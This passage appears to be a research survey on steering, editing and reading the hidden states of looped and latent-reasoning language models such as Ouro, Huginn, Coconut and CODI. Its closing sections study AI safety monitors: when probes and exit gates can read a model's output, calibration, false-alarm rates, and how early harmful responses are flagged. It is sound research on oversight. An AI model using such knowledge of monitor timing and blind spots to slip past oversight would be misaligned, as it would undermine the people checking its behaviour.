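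The contrast was larger in Ouro on a word-deletion task, although that test used only one model for each kind of training. With a map applied, the model trained on final answers solved 98.0% of the longer requests, while the step-trained model solved 7.8%. Supervising each loop can evidently set a pace that is hard to change with a later controller. Ouro's original training also supervises every loop, but the target is the same next token each time, so it may not restrict steering in the same way.

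### Failed attempts to steer towards correct answers

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to make Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with extra reinforcement learning, answer more questions correctly, which is a broader goal than choosing between two moves. Probes can partly predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer will be right, so pushing the states in the direction a probe associates with success might improve accuracy.

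Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including a probe's weights, the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers, and the gradient of a probe's score. Three used small trained networks, one of them trained with a reward for correct answers. Kirin added the directions at the last token of the prompt, at layer 36 in the runs that record a layer, but does not state in which loop or loops. The strength setting was at most 0.02. At that strength, directions of length one changed a typical coordinate of the state by only about 0.0003. Rescaled directions changed it by up to 0.016.

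None of the seven consistently raised success, but the tests were small, with 6 to 12 tasks for some directions and 18 to 42 scored results for others. For example, on 12 new tasks with four answers each, the model got 23 of 48 answers right with the network trained on rewards, 22 with a random direction of the same size and 21 with no steering. The 95% margin of error on a difference between these conditions is roughly 20 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a useful gain.

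Only one of the steering experiments specifies the loop in which it intervenes. Kirin trained a small set of extra weights so that the model would answer correctly when a fixed direction was added at layer 24 of loop 1, and incorrectly when it was subtracted. On 90 new questions, adding the direction raised success by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0. The extra weights also lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points. In the model without them, success was 55.3% with the direction and 50.8% without it. Kirin gives no interval for this 4.5-point difference, which is about the size of the margin of error in the main comparison.

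These failures are evidence against large, dependable gains from small pushes at the end of the prompt. They provide little evidence about timing, because Kirin did not compare the same direction at different loops. The pushes affected the text for about 32 tokens, but Kirin suggests that the safe strengths may have been too small. This is plausible because Ouro still answered normally with random noise as large as its state.

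Kirin favors the explanation that nothing in training connected these directions to correct answers. Steering may also be poorly suited to correcting wrong answers, which can come from many different mistakes that no single direction would fix. Wu and colleagues' maps only have to select an operation that the model has learned.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Adding a direction that detects a concept can make a model express that concept less. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) found this effect in individual attention heads of three ordinary transformers. For each head, they subtracted the average output on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. They call the difference an inverted steering vector if it separates the two kinds of text well but adding it consistently makes the model express the concept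 less.

One such vector, for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 0.97 at telling the two kinds of text apart, where chance is 0.5. Yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the researchers added more of the vector. A vector that detects a behavior well may not increase that behavior when added to the model.

Adding a vector always moves the steered head's own output towards the concept's side, but the inversion appears in later heads. Torop and colleagues steered one head at a range of strengths and measured how later heads that also detect the concept responded. These heads moved towards the concept with a regular vector and away from it with an inverted one. Each vector's score is the average slope of these responses, and a negative score means the vector is probably inverted. Calculating the score doesn't require generating any text.

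Torop and colleagues tested the score on 45 regular and 45 inverted vectors, selected for strong effects across three models and five concepts. The score's sign classified 82% of them correctly. The equal numbers in this selected sample do not show how common inversion is, and the score does not explain what causes it. Later components that oppose a signal, like the counterweights Ahmad and colleagues found, could cause inversion if their combined response outweighed the head's direct effect, but Torop and colleagues did not test this.

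Inference Time Intervention, an established method, steers the heads that best detect a concept by pushing them all towards it or all away from it. Torop and colleagues tested whether correcting the sign helps by reversing the push in heads with a negative score. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen 2.5 14B.

This is compatible with Braun's finding that steering is more reliable when the examples are well separated. Braun steered the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many heads, and the finding is a tendency across behaviours, which can have exceptions. A direction that separates the examples well is a reasonable candidate for steering, but its sign and effect still need testing.

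Unlike Torop and colleagues' models, Ouro runs each head four times. A head's output at loop 1 passes through three more loops than its output at loop 4, so the same direction could promote a concept at one loop and suppress it at another, even if a probe reads the concept equally well at both. The loop where a probe is most accurate may therefore be a poor place to steer. Calculating the score separately for each loop would test this and take little compute.

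## Which latent thought to edit in latent chain-of-thought models

Each latent step in Coconut and CODI keeps its own position, unlike the iterations of a loop, so the model can still use the other steps to produce its answer after one step is edited.

### What each step leaves behind

At every layer, the model computes two vectors for each position, a key and a value, which later positions use to find and use that position's content. The model stores these vectors and does not recompute them.

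An edit to an early step can therefore affect the answer in many ways. It changes what that step stores and the input to the next step, which in turn changes what every later step stores. An edit to a late step can affect the answer in fewer ways, and it competes with the original content that earlier steps may hold. Ouro has the opposite risk, since later loops can undo an early edit. Editing the last step's output after its final layer has no effect, because the model never feeds that output back. The next input is instead the end marker, which switches the model back to writing.

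### Swapping an intermediate result

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a very small model, a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. They trained it with CODI's method and six latent steps on calculations modulo 50, which keep only the remainder after division by 50. In the shortest version, the prompt gives three numbers and the model computes

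s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂ · x₃ + 1

For the prompt 4, 9, 3, the intermediate result s₂ is 37 and the answer is 12 (112 modulo 50). A donor prompt with the same last number, such as 5, 6, 3, has an intermediate result of 31 and an answer of 44. Liang and Pan copied the donor's hidden state into the original run at one position. If that state determines which intermediate result the model uses, the answer should change from 12 to 44.

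In a separate test, they let the answer token attend to only one position at a time among the two markers and six latent steps. The table shows both tests.

| Position | Swap changed the answer | Swap produced the donor's answer | Accuracy when only this position was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 3 | about half | – | 94% |
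| Step 4 | – | – | 80% |
| Step 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | – | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | – | 0% | 4% |

Step 5 holds enough information for the model to answer 47% of problems when the other positions are closed, yet swapping it almost never produces the donor's answer. Probes could read s₂ at all six steps with close to 100% accuracy, so the late swaps probably fail because steps 1 to 4 still hold the original value. Swapping several late steps together would test this explanation, but Liang and Pan report only swaps of one position at a time. Swapping the start marker works best, even though the answer token gets almost nothing from it directly, because the later latent steps build on it.

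The model handles the last number, x₃, differently, using it at the answer token rather than at the latent steps. After x₃ was corrupted, restoring the correct hidden states at the latent steps recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer token after the second layer brought accuracy back to 100%. Editing a latent step, whichever one is chosen, would therefore not change how the model uses x₃.

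The peak also comes early because the task is short. The model has computed s₂ by the second layer of the start marker, before the first latent step, so the steps mainly store it. With a third operation, an intermediate result forms near the end of the latent steps, and restoring the input it depends on worked best at the end marker. With four or more operations, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. In one five-operation case, the second-to-last appeared in the early steps and the last towards the end.

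A correct edit can also leave the answer unchanged because of the arithmetic. If the next multiplier is 10, intermediate results of 3 and 8 both lead to 31 modulo 50. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and so merge values. Liang and Pan argue that this merging lets the model ignore much of the early calculation. When the modulus was prime, so that no values merged, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate results were no longer readable in the latent steps.

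### Removing one step at a time

The zeroing experiment by Li and colleagues had less regular results. It used six latent steps and three pretrained base models: GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The flip rate, the share of answers that changed, varied from step to step and in several cases peaked in the middle steps. Coconut models generally had higher flip rates than CODI models with the same base, and stronger base models had lower ones.

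*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes CODI's latent states as converging on two regions and Coconut's as staying spread out. This suggests one reason for the difference between the two methods: a state that converges might recover better from a missing step, although zeroing experiments alone cannot confirm this.

Answers flip more often on GSM8K than on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that arithmetic relies more on the latent steps. The answer format may also contribute, since a disturbed calculation can end in any number, while CommonsenseQA offers only five options.

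The model also never receives a vector of zeros in training, so zeroing a state might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the missing content. A test on a Llama-based CODI model instead replaced the state with an average state or added random noise. The sensitive steps stayed much the same, though the noisier methods usually changed fewer answers. The pattern therefore does not depend on using zeros, but all these replacements could still produce states unlike those in training.

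### The influence matrix

To trace where a disturbance goes, Li and colleagues intervened at step t and made the model answer after a later step s. They repeated this for every pair of steps and collected the results in a matrix:

W(t, s) = average of KL( p(s) ‖ p(s | step t changed) )

Here p(s) is the model's probability distribution over the next token when it answers after step s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers averaged it over problems and over the tokens of the correct answer, which they supplied one by one so that random sampling could not affect the result.

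They then measured what share of the total influence fell between neighbouring steps. Six steps form 15 pairs, five of them neighbours, so evenly spread influence would give a share of 0.33. The share was at least 0.6 on GSM8K for models with written reasoning, and markedly lower for latent models. In Coconut, the strongest influence often ran from an early step to the last one.

This pattern is consistent with influence skipping over steps, but W measures the total effect of a change, including effects that pass through the steps in between. A disturbance that grew at each step would also produce a large value for steps 1 and 6 and a small one for steps 1 and 2. Liang and Pan's attention test is more direct evidence of skipping, because the answer token could use step 2 even when it couldn't attend to any later step.

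### Early preference and late commitment

An edit might be easier while the model still has more than one answer open. Li and colleagues looked for such a period on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. They sampled each question repeatedly, kept those that produced both answers, and scored each latent step by

min( P(yes), P(no) )

The score is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely and close to zero when one dominates. When they had the model rate the two answers directly, the score was low from the first steps. With a probe on the latent state, the score was much higher and dropped clearly only at the last step. They conclude that the output favours one answer early, while the hidden state keeps information about the alternative until late.

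If so, a middle step might still be a good place to change an answer that already looks settled. But a weak probe would also give scores near 0.5, even if the state held no real alternative, and the experiment did not edit the competing answers. In the tanh loop, a push reversed the outcome only if it came before the state had moved too far. These scores do not show where that point lies in Coconut or CODI.

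### Small edits to the second step

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tried gentler changes on Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their main edit turns the second latent state z₂ towards a target t without changing its length:

z₂′ = ‖z₂‖ · slerp( z₂/‖z₂‖, t/‖t‖; α )

Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) rotates the latent state towards a target state by a fraction α of the angle between them. With α = 0.1 and an angle of 60 degrees, the state turns by 6 degrees. The target is the last latent state from the most similar training problem. A second edit moves z₂ a short distance in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer.

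| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first step | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate step 2 towards the target | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move step 2 towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use another problem's latent steps | 2.5% | −0.05 |

The two edits to step 2 multiply the probability of the target answer by about 2.3 and 2.8. They also change more answers than removing every latent step does. Without latent steps, the model can often still answer from the prompt, whereas an edited step adds content that can override the prompt.

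Chang and colleagues conclude that early latent states are "causal hubs", but their removal test does not isolate the effect of early steps. It keeps the first k steps and deletes the rest, so a larger k also means fewer deletions. Keeping the first step saved only two answers in a hundred. They also do not report applying the same rotation or gradient edit at later steps.

The accuracy results provide no evidence that early edits work better. On three sets of maths problems, the edits to step 2 raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Moving the average of the last two latent states towards a state from written reasoning raised it by 0.7 to 1.5 points. These gains may be somewhat too high, since the accuracies listed for tuning one of the models exactly match its test results. The gradient edit requires the correct answer, so it shows that step 2 can influence the output but is not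 a practical way to correct unknown mistakes.

When Chang and colleagues replaced the whole latent sequence with one from another problem (the donor), only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95.0% when they replaced written reasoning. They still see evidence that a reasoning plan transfers, because 48.3% of the latent replacements shifted the model in the donor's direction. If that figure counts how often the donor's answer became more likely, it is about what chance would produce.

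### Why the most effective step varies

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from the interventions themselves.

| Intervention | What later positions receive | Why the answer might not change |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing one step | An empty and unfamiliar state | Other steps or the prompt supply the same information |
| Swapping one step | A normal state with another problem's content | Unedited steps hold the original value, or both values lead to the same answer |
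| Rotating one step | Mostly the original content, turned slightly | The direction is wrong or the change is too small |
| Deleting all later steps | A shorter latent sequence | The remaining steps or the prompt are enough |

Swapping also has a stricter measure of success, since it counts only cases where the model gives the donor's answer, while zeroing counts any change of answer, including from wrong to right. Zeroing is therefore better for finding steps that the model depends on, and swapping is better for finding where a particular value controls the answer.

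Task length is another likely reason. In the two-operation task, the only intermediate result exists before the first latent step and then spreads to the later ones. Many GSM8K problems need several operations, so an important result may first appear at step 3 or 4. If edits work best soon after a value forms, before other steps have copied it, that would explain both the early peak in the swaps and the middle peaks in the zeroing experiment. Swapping known intermediate results at every step of GSM8K problems would test this.

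The base model matters too. A pretrained model with billions of parameters can do much more while it processes the prompt than a three-layer transformer can. This may be why stronger models changed fewer answers when Li and colleagues removed a step.

### Latent steps that the model does not need

On some tasks, no latent step is a good place to edit, because the model can answer without any of them. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) inserted the end marker early in Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The models rarely needed any latent steps to give their usual answer on PrOntoQA and ProsQA, two tests of logical deduction, but they needed at least some on arithmetic.

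This helps to explain two apparent failures of editing. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent steps between questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. This changed 8 to 23% of answers in four Coconut models, compared with 53 to 75% for written reasoning. They conclude that latent steps act as placeholders. But they had trained the models on PrOntoQA, which creates little training pressure to use latent steps.

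Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, added steering vectors for sentiment, political stance and truthfulness to two Coconut-style Llama models with five latent steps. Steering at the last latent step had 27 to 70 times less effect on the first word of the answer than steering at the last token of written reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, and 9 to 14 times less in Llama-2-7B. In a related test on political stance, the strongest push moved the latent state slightly further than the state in written reasoning, so the weak effect was not due to a weak push. Classifiers could also read the relevant information from the latent states.

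Huang and Qi propose a "latent-to-language transition gap", in which changes to latent steps fail to carry over when the model starts writing. They found that the predicted words in Llama-3.1-8B changed 15 to 24 times as much at this transition as between latent steps, while the ratio was close to one with written reasoning. But a jump in predictions does not by itself show that the transition blocks an edit. They trained their models on ProsQA, and the models may have learned to ignore their latent steps. The failure at the last step also fits the swap results, in which earlier steps outweighed a late edit.

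Training can make a model rely more on its latent steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai et al., 2026) compares four methods. One, CoLaR, trains each latent state to match an average of several tokens of written reasoning. When its latent steps were removed, its accuracy fell to almost zero on GSM8K and to about the level of guessing on ProsQA. A CODI model based on Llama still solved around 30% of GSM8K problems without latent steps. An edit at the same step could therefore have very different effects in the two models.

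### A control without recurrence

Even where latent steps matter, the benefit may come from the extra positions to compute in rather than from feeding hidden states back. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a pause-token control. This model follows Coconut's training stages but fills the latent positions with fixed, learned tokens, so it can compute at those positions without any of them receiving the previous one's final state as input.

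The pause-token control reproduced patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning. On ProsQA, it showed the same pattern as Coconut, whose latent steps seem to represent several paths through a network of facts and then narrow to the right one. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results could be read from its positions more often than from CODI's, at least with GPT-2. Reading an intermediate result at a latent step is therefore weak evidence that recurrence produced it or that editing the step will change the answer.

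Aswal and colleagues then tested the models on arithmetic with all the latent positions removed. One was a Coconut model whose training sometimes mixed in examples from other stages.

| Model | GPT-2: accuracy with → without latent positions | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy with → without latent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
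| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

The standard Coconut and CODI models clearly depend on their latent positions for arithmetic, so the objection does not overturn this causal result. It is less clear whether they depend on recurrence. When the positions were removed with GPT-2, Coconut lost 28 points and the pause-token model lost only 5. With Llama, the pause-token model lost 23 points, and Coconut and CODI each lost 21. On ProsQA, removing the positions made almost no difference, except for a 4-point loss in the mixed-stage GPT-2 model.

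They also tested which positions could restore an answer. They ran the model on a different problem, copied in hidden states from the original problem at chosen positions, and calculated

recovery = 1 − KL(original ‖ patched) / KL(original ‖ different problem)

A value of 1 means the copied states fully restored the original output. On arithmetic, copying all the latent steps worked well in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, while copying any single step recovered only a little. With Llama, copying all the steps still worked well in CODI but had almost no effect in Coconut. On ProsQA, copying the latent steps recovered essentially nothing in the GPT-2 models. For realistic arithmetic, editing the whole latent sequence may therefore be more effective than searching for the best single step.

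Narrower edits showed a similar difference between tasks. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each latent state that most affected the model's error. Removing them reduced accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, removing them did no harm, but strongly amplifying them changed many answers in GPT-2 Coconut and in the pause-token model. A latent step may therefore have no effect on the answer in normal use but change it when strongly altered. Some of these edits multiplied the component along those directions by as much as 100, so the answers may have changed partly because the edited states were unlike those the model normally produces.

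When the GPT-2 version of CODI did arithmetic, the influential directions changed greatly between steps, so a steering vector found at step 2 may not work at step 3. On ProsQA, most of the GPT-2 models' latent states barely changed between steps, so it matters little which step is edited.

The swaps by Liang and Pan also give causal evidence that an intermediate result in CODI's early latent steps can control the answer. But their small model had already computed that result at the start marker. A pause-token model could do the same and copy the result to its later positions, so it might pass the same test without recurrence. The three-operation task would be a better comparison, because there the model forms a new intermediate result during the latent steps.

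## When a monitor can read what it needs

A latent step that has no effect on the answer is a poor place for an edit, but reading it can still help a monitor, which only has to predict what the model will do. The monitor must read late enough to be accurate and early enough for someone to act.

Information is present once the hidden states determine it, but a particular readout method, such as a probe or a lens, often cannot decode it until a later iteration. The output is fixed once the remaining iterations no longer change it, which can happen at a different iteration from the other two events.

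Ouro is a carry loop, so everything loop 4 computes is a function of the loop 1 states across all positions. Later loops can move information between positions and put it into a form that a simple classifier can use. So if a probe does better at loop 3 than at loop 1, information that was already in the loop 1 states has become easier to extract.

### When the output is fixed

Olszowiec and colleagues define a token's decision iteration as the first iteration from which the top-ranked token never changes again:

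t* = smallest t such that a(t) = a(t+1) = … = a(T)

Here a(t) is the top token after iteration t, and T is the last iteration. If the top tokens over four iterations are "euro", "lira", "euro" and "lira", the decision iteration is 4, even though "lira" was also the top token at iteration 2. A live monitor cannot calculate the decision iteration, because it depends on iterations that have not happened yet.

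They measured decision iterations in eight models. One, Rec-OLMo, is an ordinary model that other researchers converted into a re-read loop. The safety prompts in the table include both harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | Iterations run | Fixed at iteration 1, school arithmetic | Fixed at iteration 1, safety prompts | Iteration by which 90% are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 85% | 70% | 2–5 |
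| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 82% | 61% | 2–4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 90% | 83% | 1–2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 89% | 73% | 2–3 |
| Parcae | 8 | 88% | 85% | 2–3 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 87% | 83% | 1–2 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 36% | 32% | 2 |
| Huginn | 16 | 29% | 31% | 8–11 |

The last column gives the range over four sets of prompts. Averaged over those sets, six of the eight models fixed 76 to 89% of their answer tokens at the first iteration. In all six, the share was lowest on the safety prompts, so an early reading of the output is least reliable on the prompts that matter most to a safety monitor. LoopUS fixed nearly all of its answer tokens at iteration 2, and only Huginn fixed them gradually.

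Running Ouro for six loops instead of its usual four can lower the share of tokens that count as fixed at loop 1 but cannot raise it, because a token that stays the same for six loops also stays the same for four. The Ouro figures are therefore minimums for a four-loop run on the same text.

These averages include many easy tokens, such as the second half of a word. Ouro-2.6B fixed only 65% of its predictions at loop 1 on the prompt, where it predicts text that someone else wrote. A high average also doesn't show that the decisive token, such as the first word of a refusal, is fixed early.

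The output probabilities keep changing after the top token is fixed. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88% of the total change in the output distribution came after the decision iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues always chose the top token, so this later change did not affect the text. If the model sampled from its probabilities instead, it could still produce a different token.

### Confidence can get worse

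A monitor might rely on the model's own confidence, for instance by sending every answer below 90% to a human. This works only if confidence matches accuracy. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Olszowiec and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) · |average confidence − share correct|

A group with an average confidence of 0.9 and 70% correct predictions adds 0.2 times its share of the predictions to the calibration error. The measurement used prompt tokens, for which the true next token is known.

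Base Ouro read the prompt most accurately at about its training depth. In Ouro-1.4B, accuracy peaked at 60.5% and fell to 58.0% by loop 6, while calibration error rose from a low of 0.057 to 0.087. The Thinking versions were worse calibrated at the last loop than at the first on every dataset. In the 2.6B Thinking version, average calibration error rose from 0.136 to 0.213. The first loop was best on all three datasets with a reported best loop, so running two loops beyond its training depth cannot fully explain the decline.

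Later loops can still help the Thinking models solve problems. Kirin found that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking solved 18% of a set of logic questions with one loop and 70% with four. The fine-tuning presumably taught the model to produce answers but made it somewhat worse at predicting prompts. We can't tell from prompt tokens whether the model's confidence in its own answers also deteriorates.

Huginn's calibration error fell from 0.117 to 0.079 over 16 iterations, while Parcae's and Rec-OLMo's barely changed. In all eight models, some earlier iteration predicted the right token for 3 to 11% of prompt tokens that the last iteration got wrong. A majority vote over iterations never beat the best single iteration, so a monitor would need another way to tell which iteration to trust. Olszowiec and colleagues also cite Luo and Yu's *Prediction dynamics in depth-recurrent language models* (2026), which found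 that in Ouro and Huginn, an iteration's agreement with the final answer is distinct from its correctness.

### Exit gates as signals

Ouro's exit gate is a late sign that the output is fixed. At each loop, the gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model has not already stopped. Olszowiec and colleagues counted the gate as firing once this probability stayed above 0.5. In Ouro-2.6B, tokens were fixed after 1.4 iterations on average, and the gate fired after 4.8. The gap was 3.2 to 4.1 iterations across the four Ouro models, and 16.6 in LoopUS.

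The size of the delay depends on the criterion. Wang and Reid measured average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for Ouro's four loops. The running total, which Ouro's own stopping rule uses, passes 0.5 at loop 3. But once the model has reached loop 3, its chance of stopping there is about 0.34/0.83, or 0.41, which would not meet the stricter criterion.

Even loop 3 is later than the typical decision iteration, probably because the gate was trained on next-token error, which keeps falling as the model grows more confident in a token it has already chosen. A gate that has not fired is therefore poor evidence that the model has not yet chosen its output.

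The gate also provides little information about difficulty. The average loop at which it peaked moved by 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of maths problems in Ouro-1.4B, and not at all in the other Ouro models. Kirin used the gate to decide which questions should get more loops. Across 19 budgets and two models, the gate's assignments beat 95% of random ones only once.

Noise also affects the gate differently in different models. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state, 22 to 44% fewer tokens in Ouro-2.6B had a stopping probability above 0.5 from the third iteration on, while 25 to 54% more did in LoopUS. Olszowiec and colleagues cite *Adaptive depth in looped transformers* (2026), by Popescu and colleagues, as finding that two simpler signals, the model's confidence and the change in its predictions between loops, often match or beat a learned gate.

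### What lenses show at each loop

A lens can show content before it appears in the output, but how many loops this takes depends on the task. Wang and Reid asked Ouro for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and "Paris" was already the top token at the end of loop 1. In a riddle about a boot-shaped country, "Italy" appeared in loop 2. For 47+38, the end of loop 2 decoded to "eighty", but the full answer did not settle in the middle layers until loop 4, so a monitor reading at loop 2 would have seen only part of the answer.

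They conclude that harder tasks need more loops. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no such effect across the five difficulty levels of maths problems, with the number of changes in the top token differing by less than 0.08 per token. The two results are compatible because the first concerns a few key concepts in hand-picked prompts, while the second is an average over every token. Anyone monitoring for a particular concept should expect its timing to vary, even if the average token's timing does not.

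Lenses can also show competing answers. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, then counted the places (combinations of layer and position) where each word was among the main components of the state. In Ouro, "euro" peaked at 259 places in loop 2 and fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the run. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Huginn answered the euro, and words related to Italy appeared at only 5 places in its whole run. Someone reading Huginn's states could have seen before it answered that the step of identifying Italy was missing, but only if they knew to look for that word.

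In Huginn, the iteration at which content seems to appear depends on the lens. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first at iterations 2 and 3 through a lens aimed at iteration 4, and at iteration 7 through a lens aimed at iteration 8. The content was present throughout, but each lens could pick it up only over a short range of iterations. When Wang and Reid used only four unevenly spaced lenses, content seemed to build up with depth. With a lens for every iteration, they found that the amount of content rose over the first few iterations and then stayed roughly level until the coda.

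Applying the output head directly takes less compute, and again the best place to apply it differs between the models. In Ouro, the top token matched the next written token at 64 to 71% of positions at the ends of loops, but at only 1 to 7% in the middle of a loop. In Huginn, it matched at 15 to 25% of positions throughout the core. A monitor that uses this method should read Ouro at the ends of loops, while in Huginn every iteration gives a similarly weak signal.

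Huginn's speed may explain why Lu and colleagues saw the intermediate and final results of a sum rise together on the 67 problems they tracked. If Huginn can find "Tokyo" by iteration 2 or 3, it may also finish a one-digit sum within the first few iterations, and one reading per iteration could be too coarse to show which result came first. However, the two results swapped ranks around iteration 6 in most examples, which they don't explain.

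There may also have been little hidden reasoning to find. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with 4 iterations and 4.9% with 32. With written reasoning it solved 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

### Probes that judge answers

To test when a judgment about quality becomes readable, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers. The answers came from public datasets, and the probes read Ouro-RLTT's states as it processed them. The layer 8 probe chose a best answer 40% of the time at loop 1, 56% at loop 2 and 63% at loop 3, compared with 28% by chance. By loop 3, it was as accurate as probes on the model's last layers at loop 4.

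The loop-1 result is weaker than it looks. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33 to 42%, and Kirin could not find out why. At layer 8, the real probe beat its shuffled-label control by only 6 points at loop 1, compared with 19 at loop 4.

A probe trained at loop 1 lost 11 to 21 points when Kirin applied it at loop 4. But a probe trained at loop 4 did nearly as well at loop 1 as one trained there, with differences of −4.5, −2.1 and +0.9 points at layers 8, 16 and 24. This suggests that the direction encoding the judgment is much the same in every loop, and that the signal in loop 1 is too faint to estimate it well. It may therefore be better to train a monitor's probe on a late loop and then try it on earlier ones.

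The second loop brought the largest gain in three other Ouro models too. In Huginn, accuracy rose from 33% at the first iteration to 44% at the eighth. An ordinary transformer also supported such a probe, so a loop isn't required. A probe for one kind of judgment may not work for another. In a small test on 16 questions, Kirin used the ranking probes to predict which of Ouro's own answers were right, and the probes did no better than chance.

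Kirin therefore trained separate probes to predict, early in Ouro's written reasoning, whether its answer would be correct. These probes combined three layers from all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Because the loops were combined, the results do not show which loop matters most. Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer. On 412 responses to logic questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

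Much of this advantage could come from recognising hard questions. On 1,164 new questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the confidence baseline, including the length of the proof and which option was correct. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109 for the gain. This baseline is not a practical monitor, because nobody knows the correct option in advance.

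Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. In a set of 237 pairs, it did so in 76% of those where the wrong answer came sooner and 52% of the rest, so it may mainly detect answers reached too quickly.

The text contains the same clue. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens, scored 0.770 on the first set and matched the probe within questions on the second. The within-question test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The result is good evidence that Ouro's eventual success is partly predictable before it answers, but weak evidence that predicting it requires looking inside the model.

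### Early warnings and false alarms

Waiting usually makes a reading more accurate. A monitor that only needs to block the answer can wait for loop 4 on the last prompt token with little downside, because the model has not yet written anything. Reading at loop 1 helps mainly if someone wants to change the later loops. Waiting for the model to write more tokens is riskier, because harmful text may reach the user before the monitor acts.

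Early and late readings have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, since any monitor catches more by flagging more. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard on 15 ordinary models. This monitor compares a hidden state with the average states for harmful and harmless requests. They used prompts reworded to hide harmful content or to make harmless content look suspicious. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts, so they set the monitor to the same false-alarm rate.

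Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A false-alarm rate of 4.5% then means about 446 harmless requests flagged, whichever method is used.

| What raises the flag | When | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | end of the request | 23 of 100 | 5% |
| Latent Guard | just before the reply | 44 of 100 | 9% |
| The model's refusal | in the reply | 32 of 100 | 7% |

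A monitor that waits for the few formatting tokens between the request and the reply catches 44, nearly twice as many as one that reads before them. The earlier reading could also catch 44, but only with a lower threshold and more false alarms.

Repeated readings create a further problem. If each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one in n readings is

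1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 3.9% for four loops on one token and 98% for four loops on each of 100 tokens. Real readings are correlated, so the increase would be smaller, but a threshold chosen for one reading is still too low for a whole response.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) monitored Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary transformer, as it generated responses. They set thresholds from the highest score in each safe response. They reported the median position of the first alarm among the harmful responses that each monitor caught.

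| Monitor | AUROC on full responses | Harmful responses caught while writing | First alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way | 8.1% |
| Probe, rolling over tokens | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% of the way | 1.7% |
| Probe, latest token only | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% of the way | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, reads the text | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% of the way | 5.8% |

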